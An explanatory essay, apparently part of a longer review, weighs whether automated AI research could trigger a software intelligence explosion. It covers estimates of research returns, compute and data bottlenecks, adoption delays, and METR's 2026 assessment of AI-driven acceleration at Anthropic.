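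In a later essay for the same organisation, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended the exercise to language models and again found a substantial probability that r exceeds 1. They thought the data were too weak and the models behind the estimate too badly specified to settle the question, and they called for experiments.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used estimates of this kind to argue that AI software could plausibly improve fast enough to outpace diminishing returns. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a central value of 1.2. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and if r is 3.6, it takes about 0.6 times as long.

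Cunningham and colleagues approximate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, a shortcut that works if progress has been steady. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives an r of exactly 1. However, the growth in efficiency is uncertain. They cite one estimate that training methods improve 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models, and another that the whole development process improves tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, those figures give r values of about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1. Published estimates of this one input therefore cover most of the range between the two worked cases.

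I think r for AI software is probably near 1, but nobody knows whether it is above or below. That estimate is much more favourable to an explosion than the figures for the wider economy, but much less favourable than people who confidently predict one imply.

### How much progress could fit into a year?

How dramatic the process would be also depends on its starting speed and finishing point. Davidson and Houlden gave ranges for these and for r, then ran the model many times with values drawn from the ranges. Assuming AI has fully automated AI research, they estimated about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into one.

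The calculation ends when software reaches its effective limits. They estimated that it could improve by six to sixteen orders of magnitude before then, so the same chips could eventually do between a million and ten quadrillion times as much. This estimate is the shakiest part of the calculation. Davidson said in a discussion of the paper that he had interviewed people, asked them to guess how far efficiency could rise beyond the human brain's, and had others review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and accepted a critic's point that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions.

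The percentages depend on judgements that the simulation can't test, such as whether r is usually below 1 in reality. Still, the two figures differ enough to be informative. Even researchers who take an explosion seriously think one that fits a decade of progress into a year is unlikely.

### Chips, factories and money

So far we have assumed that the company buys no chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, in which AI could improve AI software, design better chips, and help to manufacture more of them.

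The loops would run at different speeds. A company can copy new software to all its machines almost as soon as it is ready. A better chip design has to be manufactured before it can be used, and expanding production means building factories and their equipment. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, notes that explosions that include hardware would start more gradually but could eventually become very fast. They also remain possible if the software loop plateaus or never takes off. The group thinks effective compute could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude when the hardware loops are included.

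Cunningham and colleagues also include loops in which more capable AI brings in revenue, which buys the chips and data used to produce still more capable AI. This already happens inside AI companies, though much of their spending still comes from investors. The strengths of the loops add up, so several loops can sustain acceleration together even if each is too weak to do so alone. For example, if the software loop had a strength of 0.6, where 1 is enough to sustain acceleration, economic loops with a combined strength of 0.5 would bring the total to 1.1. The economic loops would take longer to act, because companies have to wait for new chips to become available.

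The software loop could also depend on hardware. Epoch AI observes that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, which suggests that new ideas in software partly depend on better machines. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stopped growing in this example, capability would eventually stagnate even if research continued to produce better algorithms.

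### Accelerating at what?

The loop requires AI to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't treat capability as a single number, but separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, especially where a computer can easily check the answer, as in programming and parts of mathematics. Chalmers also left this possibility open.

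Even narrow progress could come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Eliminating nearly all the computing that process uses would almost halve the total, but leave almost nothing more to gain from improving it. Similarly, if a program already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential, the best AI engineer imaginable could only double that.

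If AI progress accelerated only in narrow areas, it would fall short of superintelligence. But a narrow system might discover a general improvement, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as one way narrow progress could quickly become broad.

### Naam's calculation

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He charts the loop's strength using the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies r by the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI and by the extra capability that comes from more efficient software. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

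Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their data, multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 raises the index by about 6.5 points. If r is 1, as they assume, each point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for the product to reach 1. For comparison, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. If that whole gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent, which is less than the required 15 per cent.

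On these figures the loop has a little under 60 per cent of the strength it needs, so less than a doubling would bring it to the threshold. That is much closer than Naam's result. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains, the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong. Naam's factor of five to ten corresponds to a gain of roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points, if the rest of the model stays the same.

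Assuming that AI currently gives researchers modest help is therefore enough to get a result like Naam's, without any unusual assumption about diminishing returns. That makes the result about as reliable as the productivity figures, which come mostly from people's own estimates of how much faster they work.

Naam has other reasons for doubt. He argues that real research is harder than the tests AI systems do well on, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and he says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

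Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, had introduced the essay by saying that AI would look "godlike" by 2040 with or without an explosion. His prediction is bold, but it shows why a person can agree with Naam about the loop and still accept much of the arrival claim.

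### What separates Naam from Davidson

Naam and Davidson don't need to disagree much about r. The model behind Naam's chart sets r at 1, and Davidson and Houlden's central value is 1.2, a negligible difference given the errors in both.

Davidson and Houlden differ from Naam more over what happens to the rest of the loop as machines take over research. Davidson and Houlden model the period after AI can do all of the research. In the simple model, doubling software efficiency then doubles research effort, so the other two quantities multiply to 1 and the outcome depends only on r. Naam's calculation uses evidence from a period when people still do essential parts of the work. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the project would finish only twice as fast, and improving the AI further would not speed it up. That limit would disappear once AI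 could do the human half too. The loop could therefore be weak today and strong after full automation.

Naam questions whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would cause runaway progress. One reason it might not is that research also needs computing power for experiments, and a larger AI workforce on the same chips can't run more experiments. The evidence on whether extra thinking can replace experiments is contradictory. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two reasonable versions of the same analysis.

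Cunningham and colleagues think each step in capability now adds more to research than earlier steps did. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that current feedback is probably too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but that this could change in the near future. Someone who expects the feedback to stay as weak as it is now will side with Naam, but expecting it to keep strengthening gives more reason to side with Davidson.

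Naam also takes the lack of visible acceleration as evidence, which counts against a loop that is already strong but less so against one that has only just passed the threshold. At r = 1.2, if the first doubling took a year, the second would be only about six weeks shorter, and an outside observer could easily miss that difference amid the normal variation in the pace of AI research.

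## What could keep the transition slow?

Even with a favourable value of r, the returns parameter, a shortage of something else the loop needs could prevent a fast takeoff. Researchers, human or artificial, need chips for experiments, time to train each model, and data about the work they want it to do. A finished system needs customers, laboratories and factories that can use it. Sceptics have proposed each of these needs as a reason to expect a slow transition.

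### Experiments need chips

AI research is largely experimental. Researchers try an idea on a small model, test it on bigger ones if it looks promising, and often find that it doesn't work there. A company that automated its researchers overnight would have far more ideas to test, but the same number of chips to test them on.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Let K be research compute, L research labour and Y the pace of progress, all starting at 1. In economics, a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights is Y = K^0.5 × L^0.5. Ten times the labour with the same compute then multiplies the pace by √10, or about 3.2, and more labour always increases it further.

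The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is more general. With equal weights it is Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ), which approaches Cobb-Douglas as ρ approaches 0. When ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. If ρ is −0.5, ten times the labour with the same compute reduces L^ρ to 0.32 and the bracketed sum to 0.66, so the pace rises only 2.3 times. As the number of AI researchers grows without limit, L^ρ falls towards zero and the bracketed sum towards 0.5, so the pace approaches but never exceeds 4 times its starting value.

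| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Progress starts to slow as its pace nears the ceiling, because ideas keep getting harder to find and research effort can't grow to compensate.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this using data on wages, staff, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, but if it is below 1, there is a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve without more compute. One version of their analysis gave 2.58 and the other gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow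 negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

The first version assumes that researchers need raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending, which is what would happen if compute could replace researchers. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments.

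The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is just below 1, which would indicate complements, but the margin of error includes 1.

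*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, Forethought, 2025) gives several reasons to expect a high ceiling on the pace of progress. Economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but they come from the wider economy, often in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. AI researchers could also get more from the same chips by designing better experiments, stopping failures early and extrapolating from smaller models. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at 32 times the present pace or higher.

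He also doubts that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. Over the previous ten years, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments at that scale. If such experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is a good reply only if the measured progress came from better algorithms rather than from the bigger training runs themselves.

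The two camps' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives a similar event a roughly 15 per cent chance.

Extra AI researchers can also run out of ideas while they still have chips to test them on. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but stopped making much progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent. Better agents might not stall so early, but the result is a reason not to assume that a million copies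 of a mediocre AI researcher would achieve as much as a million different researchers.

An intelligence explosion is uncertain even without a shortage of chips for training or experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model that leaves out both limits. In the model, AI has to get better at doing new research tasks and also cheaper at those it already does, and neither improvement can make up for a lack of the other. According to GovAI, the research centre that published the paper, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations. Adding limits on chips could only lower that figure.

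### Algorithms that need scale

By one estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They removed or replaced the improvements in a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for changes they couldn't test brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

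Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers trained models of different sizes. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the gain the researchers could reconstruct.

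This is a problem for estimates of r based on past growth in software efficiency. If an algorithm becomes more valuable because a company buys more chips, the usual calculation counts the whole gain as research progress, though part of it came from the chips. During a software explosion the chip supply would barely grow, so that part would disappear. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, James Tillman calculates that holding compute at a fairly low level would have lengthened the doubling time of efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. He used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results.

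The extrapolation is a weak point. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Ho calls it heroic to project the results across five orders of magnitude. Writing in early 2026, he also points out that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more plausible explanation. If so, some progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips, although the benefits of better data might also depend on scale.

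Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect lowers r but argues that it is small, because AI companies probably compare each new model with one from a few months earlier, not with an LSTM. In that case, only recent chip purchases can inflate the result, rather than all purchases since 2017.

He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 arithmetic operations and another in 2026 with three times as many. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 operations, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should also try the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, so the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient at that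 scale.

The correction from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold cuts the growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An r of 1.2, the central value in Davidson's earlier work with Houlden, would drop to about 0.9, and progress would no longer accelerate. An r of 2.1, which follows from the highest estimates of software progress, would drop to about 1.6, and progress would still accelerate. So if r is near 1, even a small correction could determine whether progress accelerates. Companies could establish the size of the correction by training models with their new methods at last year's scale and publishing the results.

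Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows whether many such methods exist.

### Training runs take time

Training a leading model from scratch takes months. If every generation needed three months of training, there could be only four generations a year, however quickly AI researchers thought. Eth and Davidson considered this a real obstacle but found possible ways around it.

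Efficiency gains are one way to shorten training runs. A company that makes training four times as efficient can train a more capable model in the usual three months, or an equally capable one in about three weeks. It can also split the gain, halving the training time while doubling effective compute. Suppose each generation brings another fourfold gain and the company splits it this way every time. If the first run takes 12 weeks, the next ones take 6, 3 and 1.5, and all the runs together take less than 24 weeks.

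This only works if researchers keep finding fourfold improvements. Each generation also gains less than it would have with a full-length run, and safety tests and checks for faults may not get shorter. Even so, training time is a poor reason to expect a takeoff lasting decades, because companies can also improve a model after its main training, or improve the software around it, without repeating that training.

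### From AI research to everything else

An AI that was better than any human at AI research would still not be superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses two milestones. A company reaches the first, Superhuman AI Researcher, when it would choose its AI researchers working alone over the best human researchers working without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

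In the group's forecasting model, further AI research produces the second milestone, so faster research brings it sooner. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this is the step people dispute most. Evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is relevant to the first milestone, but gives no reason to think the second will soon follow. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear measures of success will hold AI back, but he hasn't thought about it enough to argue for it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the stronger claim that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence.

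Slow or incomplete feedback could hold back AI progress in some fields. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours of training, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. It could play against itself repeatedly, and the rules determined who had won. An AI researcher can often test a new training method and get a score within hours. But a diplomat may wait ten years to learn whether a treaty was wise, and never finds out what would have happened without it.

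Davidson replies in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that critics confuse a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. Human learning evolved on the savannah, and people now use it to study string theory. Davidson therefore expects automated researchers to discover a method that needs no more examples than people do and works well outside AI research.

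Such a system would need much less data about each job. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would collect more than 300 years of experience. Some firms would refuse to share the knowledge that gives them an advantage, but an AI company could pay them well or train a system for their use alone. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

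He does expect data to slow the explosion itself. Today's models learn about existing techniques from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but there will be none for techniques that AI has just invented. Developers also use human experts to improve training data, which gets harder once AI is better than the experts. He would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. He is less confident about the period before the explosion, and thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

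The distinction between a network and its learning method is a strong answer to the claim that AI needs millions of examples of every job, but it is less convincing for work with slow feedback. Four months of recordings from 1,000 negotiators would show how they behaved, not how their agreements turned out five years later. However, the best human negotiators learned from a single career of equally poor feedback, and an AI that learned as efficiently from a thousand careers might well overtake them. Much therefore depends on whether AI research can produce human-level learning efficiency. Davidson thinks some combination of approaches will achieve this, though he isn't sure that training from scratch will.

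### Adoption, laboratories and factories

Other sceptics think the delay will come after the research. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed society. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

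Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing a technology from turning it into products and from the spread of those products through society. Its main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around electric power. A hospital or bank that adopts AI also has to change how people work, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and satisfy regulators. In slides on the paper, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

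Employment trends give the view some support. Radiologists have long seemed vulnerable to automation, but the journalist Derek Thompson notes that their numbers and wages are still rising. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that adoption is slow where safety is at stake but rejects the wider comparison with earlier inventions.

Laboratory work and manufacturing could also slow the transition. A superintelligent biologist might need fewer experiments than a human one, but would still have to wait for cells to grow and for trial patients to recover or get worse. Chip production needs buildings, machinery and electricity, and local opposition can block data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled over three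 years.

These delays slow AI's effects on the world much more than they slow its improvement, because AI companies can adopt their own inventions almost at once. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the main loop of AI improving AI runs inside a few companies, superintelligence could arrive while most hospitals are still deciding how to use much weaker systems.

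In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity. He added that he was not especially worried about recursive self-improvement. But a software intelligence explosion would be such a discontinuity, so someone who expects one can still accept most of what he and Kapoor say about earlier technologies.

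### Delay or prevention?

Davidson's work on data suggests that a bottleneck would prevent acceleration only if it lowers the returns to research or gets worse as research speeds up. A bottleneck that slows every step by the same proportion would only delay it. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, for example, steps that would have lasted 12, 8.5 and 6 months last 18, 13 and 9. Each step is still shorter than the one before, so progress still accelerates, but from a slower start.

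If compute and labour are complements, a shortage of chips for experiments would limit progress more as the AI workforce grows, because each added worker would achieve less than the last. Scale-dependent algorithms could prevent acceleration by pulling r below 1. Training time and the loss of human-written data seem more likely to delay acceleration than prevent it, provided that companies can shorten their training runs and AI can produce its own training data. Slow adoption would also delay the effects of AI, but it could weaken the loops in which revenue pays for more chips.

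Poor feedback outside AI research doesn't fit either group, because it might keep AI from surpassing people at politics or strategy without affecting the research loop.

Even a bottleneck that prevents lasting acceleration may first allow a large jump in the speed of research. With ρ at −0.2, a thousandfold increase in research labour would make research ten times as fast before new ideas became harder to find and began to slow it. The limit would also rise as companies bought more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If chips are the main constraint, AI would still improve at least as fast as that growth allowed, which would be fast but not explosive.

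## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In late 2026, estimates of how much AI speeds up the people who build it ranged from about 1.3 to 12 times. Hardly anyone in the debate thought it didn't help. Naam relies on modest estimates of this speed-up when he argues that the self-improvement loop is far too weak. If the true figure is near 10, he has probably underestimated the loop.

### An experiment that stopped working

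In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The result is out of date because the programmers used tools from February to June 2025, but METR's attempt to repeat the trial shows why nobody has a good result for current systems.

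The repeat began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the newcomers 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) explained in February that these figures probably understate the speedup, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were dropping out. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

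METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but that its own data were very weak evidence of how much more. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only the effect on a programmer's tasks, not how much faster a company's models were improving, which also depends on experiments, ideas and chips. METR needed a company's internal records to measure that.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

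Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment, which ran at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, including the date each became available to most employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

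The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 AECI scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end is barely an acceleration, and the result depends on the choice of method at least as much as on noise in the data.

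METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the team had some internal disagreements.

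Including models from every developer brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The index has other weaknesses. It mostly covers work a computer can grade, and Anthropic's newer models are running out of questions they get wrong. METR also warns that models may have become too closely fitted to the tests, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

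Researchers also dispute whether the graph shows a faster trend or a single jump. Claude Mythos, a model family larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, scored much higher than its predecessors. A jump from one big new model would be weak evidence about the speed of later progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because their scores kept climbing steeply. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. That would still be a large acceleration, though smaller than METR's.

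### How much of it is AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, that guess implies it would be improving them at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

This guess is much less certain than the measured pace. METR said it had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about that role. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped start it in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon.

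Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. That would be important evidence about whether such constraints will slow a takeoff, as sceptics expect. But Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found good evidence that bottlenecks are absent or didn't see any.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and several intermediate measures. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

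METR volunteered several reasons for caution about that judgement. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, it has already contradicted Anthropic in public.

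The public version of Anthropic's August risk report, as Brinsa recounts, described research as significantly faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and judged that the public report understated what was happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

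### From double the progress to ten times the labour

For the pace to double, AI would have to make the researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

Cotra's calculation begins with effective compute, which is the product of training compute and better methods, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose that chips and methods each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while chips still contribute one, methods have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. If methods used to supply two-thirds of the growth, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. She estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because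 the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Under the simple Cobb-Douglas assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired gain. A twofold to threefold gain therefore requires a labour uplift of between 4 and 9 times.

Finally, faster research uses up easy discoveries sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips were enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. At double the pace, ideas get harder to find more quickly, but Anthropic can't hire much faster than before, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady. Cotra suggests that after several months of this, the uplift may need to be about 10, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

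Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. They would think, read, talk and write code ten times as fast, but their experiments would still run on the same chips at the same speed. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

The table shows how much this result depends on METR's estimate by repeating the first two steps for the different speeds METR found. The lower number in each range applies if better methods previously supplied two-thirds of progress, and the higher number applies if they supplied half.

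| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of better methods | Labour uplift, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternative analyses) | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's alternative analyses) | 3.9 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 |

Squaring the pace magnifies any error in it. METR's lowest and highest estimates of the pace differ by less than a factor of three, but the uplifts they imply differ by more than a factor of ten. The equal-weights assumption also makes it easier to attribute the faster pace to AI labour. If researchers and experiments are harder to substitute for one another, with ρ at −0.5 in the CES formula, making methods improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast would take 14 to 42 times the labour. Figures that large make it more likely that something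 besides labour has contributed.

### More chips for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings and published an explanation of them, then changed his mind within weeks. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend.

A model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, implies that giving Anthropic's researchers twice the experiment compute that the trend predicts would raise overall progress to 1.24 times the old pace, without any extra help from AI. Cotra's simpler assumptions give a similar 1.21 to 1.28. They also imply that doubling experiment compute halves the labour uplift needed for any given pace, so the 9 at the top of her range would become 4.5.

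Tadepalli thinks such a shift is extremely likely. A company whose researchers can suddenly test ideas faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and he says it would be crazy for Anthropic not to. This is his strongest objection because it holds even if METR measured the pace accurately and Anthropic's staff don't exaggerate.

It would also make the acceleration weaker evidence for a fast takeoff. AI would still be partly responsible, since it gave the company a reason to move the chips. But a company can move only so many chips to experiments before it has too few left for training or serving customers. After that, experiment compute can grow only as fast as the total supply, whereas AI labour could keep improving.

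### What staff say about themselves

The 12 at the top of the range comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work. METR gave the polls little weight because people had put little thought into their answers. Cotra observes that the poll results match her figure of about 10 surprisingly well. The match does little to confirm her figure, because that figure can vary widely.

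Greenblatt's term "serial labor acceleration" helps explain what such a number would mean. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold acceleration means the company would do equally well without its AI if every technical employee could somehow work four hours for every hour that passed, meetings included. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that its AI was that useful.

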